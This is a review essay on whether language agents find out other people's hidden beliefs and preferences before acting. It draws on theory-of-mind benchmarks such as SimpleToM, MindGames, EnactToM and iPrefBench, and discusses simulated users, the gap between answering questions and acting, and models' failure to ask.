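# Whether language agents find out what others believe and want before acting

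## What it means to inquire before acting

A language agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for people using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains that the agent consists of the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to other software and returns the results. Such agents book tables, buy tickets and answer mail. In many of these jobs, the right action depends on what some person believes or wants, and often nobody has told the agent what that is.

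*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test of phone agents with the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The request doesn't name the restaurant or give the time or the number of people. One place dominates the phone's record of past reservations, so the agent can identify the restaurant by reading the record. The record doesn't settle the time or the party size. Even if the owner ate at half past seven with three friends last time, only the owner knows who is coming tomorrow. The agent can ask, or it can accept the booking app's default time and party size, make the booking and report that the job is done. *iPrefBench* also counts asking about the restaurant as a fault, since an assistant that asks for things it could look up saves its owner very little trouble.

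### Beliefs, preferences and the false-belief test

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behaviour. A hidden mental state is a belief or preference of another party that the agent has not been told and must infer or ask about. In the restaurant case, when the owner would like to eat is a preference, and how many guests the owner expects is a belief. The belief could be false, because a guest may have fallen ill an hour ago, whereas a preference can change or conflict with another preference but can't be false in that way.

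The difference between belief and desire matters because people act on both together. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north parking lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. Harold wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is in the north lot, so he will walk north and be disappointed. He would walk south if he believed the truck was there, and he wouldn't go at all if he no longer wanted the food, say because he had eaten pizza at eleven. To predict where Harold will be at noon, someone needs to know both what he wants and what he believes.

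Harold's story is a variant of the false-belief test, which developmental psychologists devised for young children. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The child must then say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, and to give it for the right reason, the child has to distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is. Children typically develop this ability between the ages of three and seven, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Researchers later gave the same stories to language models.

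*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes two criticisms of the Sally-Anne test. The first is that a test-taker can pass without attributing a belief to Sally, by applying the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. The second is that the test is "spectatorial", meaning that the test-taker predicts how a situation will turn out without being part of it.

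The second complaint is more serious for an agent that has to find things out. The story of Sally gives its reader every fact they need, including that she didn't see the marble move. The reader has nobody to question and nothing to do afterwards. We can easily write a spectatorial version of the restaurant case. Dana is taking five friends to dinner at eight. Her phone agent, which doesn't know this, books a table for two at seven. How will Dana feel when she arrives? A language model could answer that correctly every time and still book the table for two when it runs on Dana's phone.

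### Literal, functional and planning theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal from functional theory of mind in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test language models for theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is correctly answering questions about what someone else believes, wants or will do. Functional theory of mind is choosing actions that fit what others believe, know or want.

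Their illustration is a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who plays Rock a hundred times in a row. After a few rounds any attentive player can predict the next move, which is literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is using that prediction to play Paper. A player could predict Rock correctly in every round and still choose evenly among the three moves. That policy is safe against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but against this opponent it wins only about a third of the rounds, while Paper would win them all.

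Riemer and colleagues measure the two separately. The literal score is a distance between the moves that the player predicts and the moves that the opponent makes, in the simplest case the percentage of wrong predictions. The functional score is a regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best possible play against that particular opponent:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the reward the best response would have earned, and $T$ is the number of rounds. A win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, playing the three moves equally often averages 0 per round and always playing Paper earns 1, so the player with perfect predictions has an expected regret of 100 after 100 rounds.

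In this game, though, the player can learn the opponent's habit just by watching. An agent that needs to know how many guests Dana is having can't find out by waiting. It has to take an action meant to draw out what another person has in mind. To describe such actions we need the third notion, planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of another's mind to plan steps, including questions, that change what the other believes or does.

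The idea goes back to Ho and colleagues, who criticize research for treating theory of mind almost entirely as a device for prediction. They compare this to thinking that a theory of cooking is mainly good for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. Suppose Harold has a friend, Grace, who knows where the truck is and wants him to get his lunch. Suppose also that Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door reliably predicts that he will go to that lot. If Grace urges him to use the south door, he will still believe the truck is in the north lot and will walk around to it. If she tells him to look out of the south window, he will see the truck. To work out which to try, Grace needs more than a model of correlations. She needs a causal model, which includes the fact that seeing produces belief and that belief and desire together produce the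 walk.

Ho and colleagues write about changing minds, as teachers do, or friends who want to cheer somebody up, but they don't discuss asking questions. Moore and colleagues added that step and introduced the name "planning theory of mind". In their example, a persuader tries to talk someone into a vegan diet. A persuader who doesn't know whether this person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends hours in the kitchen can ask. The persuader then has to work out how each possible argument would affect a person with those values, and judge when they know enough to start arguing. Asking is a matter of planning because a question is useful only if it leads to a better choice later.

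The functional and planning notions of theory of mind differ in kind, though they are easy to confuse. Riemer and colleagues define the functional notion by results. An agent has it if it responds well to its partners, and they say explicitly that it needs no internal model of anyone. The planning notion is a claim about what happens inside the agent. An agent can therefore ask excellent questions without any planning theory of mind, just as a restaurant's online booking form asks every visitor for a time and party size without any insight into them. Ho and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell whether someone who successfully influenced another person used a model of that person's mind or acted out of habit. The same problem arises for questions. The difference hardly matters to Dana, who wants dinner, but it begins to matter when a request is of a new kind, for which the agent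 has no set questions.

### The steps of an inquiry

Asking involves several steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) divides the handling of an ambiguous request into three: deciding when to ask for clarification, deciding what to ask, and responding properly to the answer. Two earlier steps bring the total to five. The agent must be able to act sensibly on a person's mental state when told what it is, or asking won't help. It must also notice when it lacks that information, or it will have no reason to ask.

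| Step | In the restaurant case | How a failure looks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reason from a known state | Dana's first message already includes "at eight, six of us" | The agent books another time or size, though it had both in writing |
| Notice that a state is unknown | Nothing on the phone settles tomorrow's party size | A finished booking for two, with no remark that "two" was a guess |
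| Judge whether to ask | One short question costs Dana less than a wrong table | A guess where asking was cheap, or a string of questions that includes "which restaurant?" |
| Ask well | One message requests the time and the party size | "Anything else I should know?", or a question about the time alone |
| Use the answer | Dana replies "eight, six of us" | A table for two at seven, after Dana has answered |

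The entries in the right-hand column can overlap. An agent that never noticed the missing party size and an agent that noticed it, decided that asking wasn't worth the trouble and guessed will produce the same booking for two. Someone who sees only the booking can't tell which step failed. To find out, a researcher has to read the model's written reasoning, if there is any, or ask the model separately to list what the request leaves open.

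A lucky guess can also hide an agent's failure to ask. If Dana did want a table for two, the agent that guessed without asking her appears to have served her well. Ning and colleagues guard against this by choosing, where they can, a true value that differs from the app's default, so that an agent that accepts the default will usually be wrong.

The steps also depend on each other. Zhang and Choi point out that whether a question is worth asking depends on how good the question will be and on what the agent can do with the reply. They therefore use a separate procedure, with access to all the possible meanings of the request, to write the clarifying question and the answers in advance. The model under test only has to decide when it needs them and respond once it has them. This isolates those two steps but leaves the model's ability to write the question untested.

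### Being able to and being disposed to

The first and last steps concern what an agent can do with information it has, while the second and third concern whether it seeks information it lacks. Psychologists of education drew a similar line for people long before anybody drew it for software. In a 1992 paper that Time's *7 Ways to Think More Strategically* quotes, one of them, Tishman, distinguished being able to play a tune on a piano from being disposed to play. Plenty of people would say they can play but aren't disposed to.

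Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, broke good thinking down into ability, inclination and sensitivity to occasion. Dede and Etemadi (2021), in *Why Dispositions Matter for the Workforce in Turbulent, Uncertain Times*, define sensitivity as the probability of noticing an occasion to use the ability, and inclination as the intention to follow through. Their example is a warehouse foreperson who plans the movement of supplies very well but never thinks of applying the same skill to staff. More training in logistics would not help, because the foreperson already has the skill.

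A language agent's disposition to inquire is how readily it asks or probes without being told to, as distinct from whether it can use the answers. "Disposition" here means a pattern in behaviour and doesn't imply curiosity or reluctance. Sensitivity corresponds to the second step of the chain, and inclination corresponds roughly to the third. Asking well is hard to classify as either disposition or ability, because wording a good question takes skill, and an agent may have that skill but seldom use it.

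Ordinary tests are badly suited to detecting a disposition. *Intelligence in the Wild*, a review of research on thinking dispositions, argues that dispositions matter in everyday circumstances, where no carefully framed test tells people which intellectual task to attempt. The false-belief question "Where will Sally look?" directs the test-taker's attention to Sally, whereas a request to book a restaurant does not direct an agent's attention to Dana's plans. The remedy is to run one task in two versions, one that supplies the other party's mental states and one that withholds them, as Moore and colleagues did in their persuasion game, MindGames. An agent that does well only when it has the information can evidently use it, so the trouble must lie somewhere in getting it. Even then, a single failure may come from the format of the test or the wording of the instructions. Van Duijn and colleagues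 address this with a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion.

### Simulated users

Testing whether an agent asks questions requires someone to answer them. In most studies this is a simulated user, a program that plays the user and holds the hidden information. Ning and colleagues build theirs from a language model. They give it a detailed profile of an invented phone owner, Jordan Avery, and any facts the task requires, such as tomorrow's party size. The agent under test never sees this material, but it has a record of Avery's past activity and a command for messaging Avery. The simulated user replies in character, under instructions to answer only what the agent asks.

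Moore and colleagues rely much more on fixed rules. A language model sorts each message by whether it states a fact about the proposals, asks what the simulated party knows, or asks what that party values. An ordinary program then picks a stock reply and computes which proposal the simulated party now prefers. This party answers truthfully, and it too never volunteers anything. Zhang and Choi use an even simpler stand-in, ready-made answers with no conversation.

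Researchers use programs in place of people because programs are easier to control. To score an agent, a researcher must know exactly what the hidden state was and be able to present the same state to every agent being compared. When Moore and colleagues replaced their program with human participants, they could use only 184 of the 413 games they collected. In 47 games, play ended early. In another 182, the participant had been told to act on an assigned set of values but started from a choice that did not fit them. People must also be paid by the hour, which rules them out for most training, where an agent may need a very large number of practice conversations.

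The simulated Avery doesn't mention the party size unprompted, because otherwise an agent that had never noticed it was missing would pass. But real people do mention such things ("Sam's coming too, so six"), and Moore and colleagues concede that their program may disadvantage persuaders that rely on cues from a cooperative partner. An agent might therefore do better with a talkative owner than its score indicates. The score can also overstate how well an agent would do, because these simulated users reply at once to whatever it asks, whereas Dana may be in a meeting until five, and by then the restaurant may be full.

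## Reasoning from mental states that are already known

If Dana's first message includes "at eight, six of us", her agent only has to act on what she wrote. Language models almost always correctly answer direct questions about what another person knows, but they are much less reliable when they have to draw a conclusion from that knowledge without being told that it matters.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

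Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test models on two-sentence stories in which a character lacks a fact that the reader has. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three two-choice questions. The mental-state question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The behaviour question is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. For the judgement question, the model is told that she paid and must decide whether that was reasonable.

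Mary isn't aware of the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. All three answers depend on what Mary knows. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so a model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models drafted 3,600 of these stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted.

GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models in the study, answered 98.5% of the mental-state questions correctly, but only 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the judgement questions. The older GPT-4o scored 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 15.3% means that the model usually answers as though Mary knew about the mould. GPT-4o made the same mistake in a story where Emily walks past her neighbour carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It predicted that the neighbour would keep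 a safe distance and alert animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it gave the same wrong answer. Its reasoning covered the danger of the snake at some length but never mentioned that the neighbour couldn't see into the toolbox.

The judgement scores may slightly exaggerate the problem. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew, or wise given what was in the can, and a model that takes it in the second sense will answer wrongly even if it correctly infers what Mary knew. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity.

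Gu and colleagues call the mental-state question "explicit" theory of mind and the other two "applied", though the model still only answers questions in the applied cases. By Riemer and colleagues' definitions, all three questions test literal theory of mind, because the model never has to do anything that affects Mary. The gap therefore appears even when the model doesn't have to act.

### Missing capacity or unused competence

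Gu and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap without retraining. The most effective was a reminder that gave the model no new information. They put the mental-state question and the model's own answer back into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgement.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement | Judgement with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
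| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |

A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped far less. With it, GPT-4o's behaviour score fell slightly, to 47.3%. Telling the models to think step by step raised two of the three models' behaviour scores, but all three still scored below 40% on judgement.

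Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, propose two hypotheses for the gap. Either models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or they have the relevant social knowledge but fail to apply it consistently under ordinary conditions. Models would need to gain new reasoning abilities if the first hypothesis is right, but only to be prompted or trained to use what they already know if the second is.

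Their most striking case is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. On the SimpleToM stories, it recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, a gap that its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show. A reminder alone raised behaviour prediction to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues also briefly trained some of the model's weights on an answered practice question before each test question. This raised behaviour prediction to 37.1% without the reminder and 69.7% with it, so the reminder accounted for most of the improvement.

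This looks like good evidence for unused competence, but I would not be the only reader to hesitate over it.

A score of 63.2% is only thirteen points above chance, and the reminder spares the model part of the task by showing which fact matters. Showing Llama an answered example instead raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both scores should have risen if the example had simply let Llama use a general understanding of Mary's position that it already had. On another test, about mental states that change over time, Saxena and colleagues gave three models tables listing the characters' states, and the best model still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly. They conclude that some of the failures are recoverable and leave open whether the models also lack a capacity.

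All three models that Saxena and colleagues tested are small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models may behave differently. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on the same stories and got 88.1% on mental states and 38.5% on behaviour, a gap of about 50 points, whereas Saxena and colleagues found a gap of 70.

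Larger models can fail too, even when given a full description of someone's state of mind. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a profile of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, taken from a real counselling, support or fundraising conversation. Without seeing the conversation, the models had to pick its continuation from four options. Most scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-5 scored between 14% and 17%. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87%. A professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 items in a small sample, so the task is possible.

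Scores that far below chance suggest that something about the wrong options leads the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those options, and Yadav and colleagues concede that traces of its style may remain. When they replaced the wrong options with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counselling items rose to about 95%. The hard version therefore shows that most models can't make fine distinctions between plausible continuations, though they may still be able to make some use of a profile.

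### Choosing a move

An agent has to act on what it and others know, as well as predict what people will do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests 28 models on this in a text game. The model plays on a team of two against another team of two. Players put objects into containers, move them around, and leave or re-enter the room, and nobody outside the room knows what happens inside. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.

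Before the answer, the model can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player what it holds, or pass. The model loses half a point for asking or telling and nothing for passing. When a teammate must answer, the model should tell them the contents if they missed a switch and pass if they saw everything. It should ask when it must answer itself, has left the room while others stayed behind, and has a teammate who knows the current contents. The model can ask only about a container's contents, never about what somebody wants.

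The best models came close to perfect on every part of the game when they could write out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any part, while the most recent models matched the human players at tracking what a teammate knew. But none did notably better than chance at recognizing that its own information might be out of date, and they passed when they should have asked.

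Some of those passes could be defended. Asking takes away half a point but secures a one-point answer, for a net gain of half a point. Passing gains the whole point if nobody has moved the object, so a player who thinks the object is more likely than not to still be there does better on average by passing. But Ackerman also asked six of the more capable models, with no points at stake and again without written reasoning, whether they knew for certain what the container held. They were right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% when asked whether their teammate knew. The models seem to have trouble noticing their own ignorance, at least when they have to answer at once.

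In another control, Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed, much as the REVEALED condition of MindGames shows the persuader the other party's mental states. The capable models' score for deciding whether to correct a teammate's belief rose from 64.3% to 97.4%, and their score for deciding when to ask rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. The seven weakest models hardly improved, although they understood the list. Choosing the right move from known mental states is therefore a separate skill, which the stronger models have and the weaker ones mostly lack.

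Planning theory of mind also requires the agent to change what somebody believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this through actions alone. In a typical task, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The model can achieve this by bringing Olivia and the laptop together in the break room, sending her to the cafeteria, and only then moving the laptop to reception.

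The model gets no list of the characters' beliefs, but it can work out all of them. According to the instructions for the human participants, everyone starts in the same room, and people believe only what they have observed. The characters go where the model sends them and do nothing on their own. The model's six actions only move people and objects or change an object's state, so it cannot ask the characters questions, but it would learn nothing new by asking.

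GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals that involved a false belief, compared with about 55% for the human participants, who used a drag-and-drop screen. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% of the question versions but only 48% of the action versions, a familiar gap between answering and acting. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, so at least one model from 2025 could plan around beliefs about as well as it could describe them when those beliefs were simple and could be inferred.

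### When each agent holds part of the information

Agents do much worse when several must work together and each holds information that the others lack. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places two or more agents in a simulated house with a shared job, such as putting an object on a particular cabinet. Each agent receives private "secrets", such as which cabinet is the right one or which rooms the agent can't enter. The secrets never include instructions for coordinating. Each agent can send only a limited number of messages, and in over half of the tasks some agents can't message each other directly.

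To specify who has to know what, Juneja and colleagues use a knowledge operator. $K_a(\phi)$ means that agent $a$ knows the fact $\phi$, either from seeing it or from a message. The operators can be nested:

$$K_a(K_b(\phi))$$

This means that $a$ knows that $b$ knows $\phi$. If $\phi$ is "the bowl is on the table", $b$ satisfies the inner part by seeing the bowl there, and $a$ satisfies the whole formula by learning that $b$ has seen it. The tasks go up to three levels.

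Before admitting a task, the researchers ran it with all secrets revealed to every agent and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this control, 51% of the tasks would have been physically unsolvable even with full information. The control shows that the agents can navigate the house and handle the objects. It is weaker evidence that they can reason from known mental states, because when every agent knows everything, there are few differences between their minds to reason about.

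In the main test, the agents do not share their secrets. Juneja and colleagues count a task as solved if the objects end up as the goal requires. They then ask each agent what another agent knows. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models solved any task in all three of its runs, but on average the models answered the questions about other agents' knowledge correctly 45.0% of the time.

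Those two figures are measured differently, since one requires success in all three runs and the other is an average over single runs. Measured the same way, the gap is smaller but still wide. Averaged over single runs, the models solved about 5% of the hard tasks, compared with the 45.0% on probes. When success in all three runs is required for both, the figures are 0% and about 16%.

| Model | Standard: solved | Standard: probes | Hard: solved | Hard: probes |
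|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

The table gives single-run averages. An asterisk marks models with missing runs, which count as failures. The percentages are consistent with about 40 tasks in each half, fewer than the 150 in the benchmark.

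Some of the gap between completion scores and probe scores on the hard tasks comes from how the tasks were selected. A language model wrote them after seeing example tasks, 90% of which current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. Selecting for tasks that models fail to complete lowers completion scores but doesn't necessarily affect probe scores. The failures came from GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model and DeepSeek-v3.2, but selecting against those particular models can't explain the whole gap, because the two Gemini models' scores fell just as steeply from the standard tasks to the hard ones. The 0.0% score shows that all these models coordinate badly on some solvable tasks, but it doesn't estimate how often they would fail in an ordinary household.

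The results on the standard tasks are harder to reconcile with the idea that models know what their partners know but fail to act on it. Both Gemini models scored 12 to 15 points higher at solving these tasks than at answering probes, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. Among the models with complete runs, only o3 did better on the probes, as expected. An agent can solve a task and fail its probes because the solution depends only on where the objects end up, while the probes may test knowledge that the agents didn't need to put them there.

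Juneja and colleagues read the logs of 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of the failures to poor handling of who knew what. In one run, the agent that knew the right cabinet reported it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, the only agent with a vital fact first wrote to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent something irrelevant to the partner it could reach. These are mostly failures to share information. The researchers had no category for failing to ask, so the audit doesn't show whether the partners ever requested the missing fact.

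### From better test scores to better help

If weak theory of mind were the only cause of the gap, strengthening it should make models more helpful to the people they talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, checked this with four techniques that raise scores on story tests. One prompt instructs the model to foresee what may happen and reflect on it, and another instructs it to take the person's perspective. The other two techniques retrain the model, first on worked examples and then, as a separate method, by rewarding correct answers. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and the first three to GPT-4o, on which they couldn't use the reward method.

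No technique produced a statistically significant gain on goal-oriented tasks, where a simulated user wanted help with mathematics, physics, moral questions, code or a document. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the question-answering tasks rose from 83.18% to at most 83.43%. Llama's fell slightly with every technique, and retraining on worked examples lowered its physics score by 6.55 points, a significant drop.

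This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Whether a chat about a physics problem ends in the right answer depends mainly on physics, so better insight into the user can't help much. A task like Dana's booking, where success depends on what one person has in mind, would be a fairer test, but the study has few such tasks.

Results were mixed for counselling and emotional support. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating in mental-health conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but significant gain. Retraining Llama improved its listening in places but made its replies worse on ethics, and in the emotional-support conversations the reward method lowered its ethics rating from 5.92 to 5.52. Gong and colleagues also had 100 people talk about a problem of their own choosing, such as a job crisis, and rank the replies of the different versions without knowing which was which. The participants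 showed no significant preference for any version of either model. This test with people covered only supportive conversations, so the findings on goal-oriented tasks come entirely from simulated users.

In one exchange, a user remarks that they took photos at an art gallery. The unmodified model invites them to ask any questions they have. The models modified with these techniques respond more attentively, but they are still guessing what the user might want to know.

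## The same mental states, given and hidden

In the game MindGames, persuaders are either shown the other party's beliefs and preferences or have to find them out, and the task is otherwise the same. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game and compared 124 people with several language models. In 2026, Moore and colleagues used the game to test a newer model, OpenAI's o3. They also ran two experiments in which people, rather than a program, played the other party, but nearly all the results below come from games against the program.

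### Three proposals and nine facts

In each game, a persuader has to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target is a bot that follows fixed rules. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts in all. One scenario is about AI policy, and its attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The others are about settlements on the Moon, ocean energy, education, and meat in a school lunchroom. The persuader knows all nine facts and has eight messages of up to 300 characters each to persuade the target.

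The bot starts with only five of the nine facts. It also has a set of values: it likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute. It gives a proposal one point for each effect it knows of that suits its values, subtracts one for each that goes against them, and chooses the proposal with the highest total. If two proposals tie for the highest total, it keeps the one it chose earlier. The values vary at random from game to game and needn't be sensible. In one game the bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, so a persuader who assumed that everyone wants good schools would have argued in the wrong direction.

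A message can contain disclosures, appeals or both. A disclosure tells the target a fact about one of the proposals ("Proposal A will increase development speed"), and an appeal asks what the target knows or values. The bot believes every disclosure and answers every appeal truthfully, no matter how eloquent the message is, but it never volunteers information.

The AI-policy game in the 2026 paper shows how this works. The persuader wants proposal A. The bot likes all three attributes and, on the facts it has, prefers C. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety and control, or that B both speeds up development and increases public trust. The scoring rules and the bot's choices determine how far apart the three totals must be. With A's starting total set at zero, the game runs as follows:

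| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | The bot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
| Also: C reduces safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also: B speeds up development | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, again because of the tie |
| Also: B increases public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader can win with two disclosures. Praising A only brings it level with C, so the persuader must also say something against C. Revealing all nine facts loses the game, because the bot then prefers B. Moore and colleagues call that position a "sink state" because no further message will change the bot's preference.

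In the REVEALED condition, the persuader's screen shows what the bot knows and values, and a single well-chosen message can win. The HIDDEN condition differs only in leaving this information off the screen. The 2025 instructions warn every persuader that the other player may not know all the facts and may have any set of preferences, but they don't tell the persuader to ask about either.

### How often luck would win

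A persuader's chance of winning by luck is much lower than one in three, even though there are three proposals, because the bot starts out preferring a different proposal from the persuader's and would prefer yet another if it knew everything. Moore and colleagues model luck as a persuader that discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some. Two of the nine facts are needed for a win, two would spoil it, and the bot already knows the other five, so hearing them again changes nothing. The persuader wins if it draws both needed facts and neither spoiler.

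Each draw avoids the spoilers with probability 7/9, so all $n$ draws avoid them with probability $(7/9)^n$. When that happens, every draw has come from the remaining seven facts. A particular needed fact then fails to turn up with probability $(6/7)^n$, and both fail to turn up with probability $(5/7)^n$. Subtracting the first of these probabilities once for each needed fact counts the games that lack both facts twice, so the formula adds those games back once:

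$$P(\text{win}) = (7/9)^n \times [1 - 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]$$

Six disclosures give about a 7.5% chance (0.221 × 0.340), the highest for any number of disclosures. With only two, the persuader would have to pick exactly the right pair, and the chance is 2.5%. With twelve, it is 3.4%, because at least one spoiler will almost certainly have come up. Moore and colleagues rounded the baseline up to 10% for their statistical tests of this version of the game.

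Random telling may work slightly more often than the 7.5% the formula gives. In the example above, one fact about B only brings B level with A, and a bot that has already moved to A stays there, but the formula counts that game as lost.

### What people and models achieved

| Persuader | REVEALED | HIDDEN |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 78% | Not significantly above 10% |
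| DeepSeek-R1 | About 70% | Similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models | 20% or less | Similar to o1-preview |
| o3 (April 2025) | 65% | 6% |

People and o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human scores come from 2025, and the 2026 paper reuses them for comparison with o3.

The 2025 paper gives inconsistent figures for o1-preview's score in HIDDEN. Moore and colleagues report that the model gained 68 points when they revealed the bot's mental states, which implies a HIDDEN score of 10%. They also report that people scored 11 points higher than the model in HIDDEN, which implies 18%. Where they compare versions of the game, they give its normal score as 20%. They did find that people's advantage over o1-preview in HIDDEN was statistically significant.

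OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering. That seems to help in REVEALED, where GPT-4o and the Llama models did badly even though they were given all the information they needed. The weakest models in Ackerman's team game had a similar problem. Giving them a list of who knew what did not consistently improve results for six of the seven, although such models answered direct questions about a teammate's knowledge correctly 86.4% of the time. In HIDDEN, the reasoning models lost their advantage. o3 fell from 65% to 6%, which is the clearest evidence in either paper that a model can use someone's mental states well and still fail when it has to find them out.

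These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. GPT-5, which came out after o3, planned around other people's beliefs fairly successfully in the test by Slater and colleagues, who regard MindGames as the closest study to theirs in intent. But GPT-5 had nothing useful to learn by asking anyone in that test, so we can't infer from its success how it would do in HIDDEN.

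The human success rate was low, at 29%, and varied widely between people. Some never won a game, while others won every game they played. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants struggled to read and understand the instructions. Participants could also practise, since they played 3.2 games on average, and some began winning after losing the first. The models had no memory of earlier games.

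It is also strange that people did no better when they could see the bot's mental states on the screen. Their scores in the two conditions didn't differ significantly, but if anything they did worse with the information. An error forced the researchers to rerun the REVEALED condition later, so the two sets of human games were played at different times. This matters for the claim that people gain nothing from being told the mental states, but not for the comparison between people and models within HIDDEN.

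### Asking too little and telling too much

Moore and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models failed in HIDDEN because they didn't ask. Their main evidence is how often a persuader asked about all of the bot's values and all of its knowledge. People did this in about 40% of games, and the models did it in 0% to 23%. The count includes questions such as "What is your top choice?", whose answer depends on both values and knowledge without stating either. When the researchers left such questions out, everyone's rate fell, but people's rate was still far higher than the models'.

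The 2026 figures for o3 make this explanation look incomplete. They are averages per game:

| | HIDDEN: appeals | HIDDEN: disclosures | REVEALED: appeals | REVEALED: disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In HIDDEN, o3 made about three-quarters as many appeals as people did, but more than twice as many disclosures. It also disclosed more in HIDDEN, where it didn't know what would help, than in REVEALED, where it did. People disclosed about the same amount in both conditions and made many more appeals in HIDDEN.

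By the baseline formula, five or six disclosures chosen at random would win about 7.5% of games, and o3 won 6%. Whatever o3 learned from its questions, it did no better than if it had chosen its disclosures at random. Two or three random disclosures would win between 2.5% and 5% of games, but people won 29%, so many of them must have been choosing deliberately what to say. This comparison is rough because games varied a lot around the averages, but the difference is large.

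The order of asking and telling also matters, because nobody can take back a disclosure. In their first message, people disclosed 0.5 facts on average and o1-preview disclosed 2.3. People also asked more in that message, covering an average of one of the bot's values and 1.7 of the facts it might know, compared with 0.6 of each for o1-preview. No people had won after one message, but 20% had won by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models won about as often with one message as with eight.

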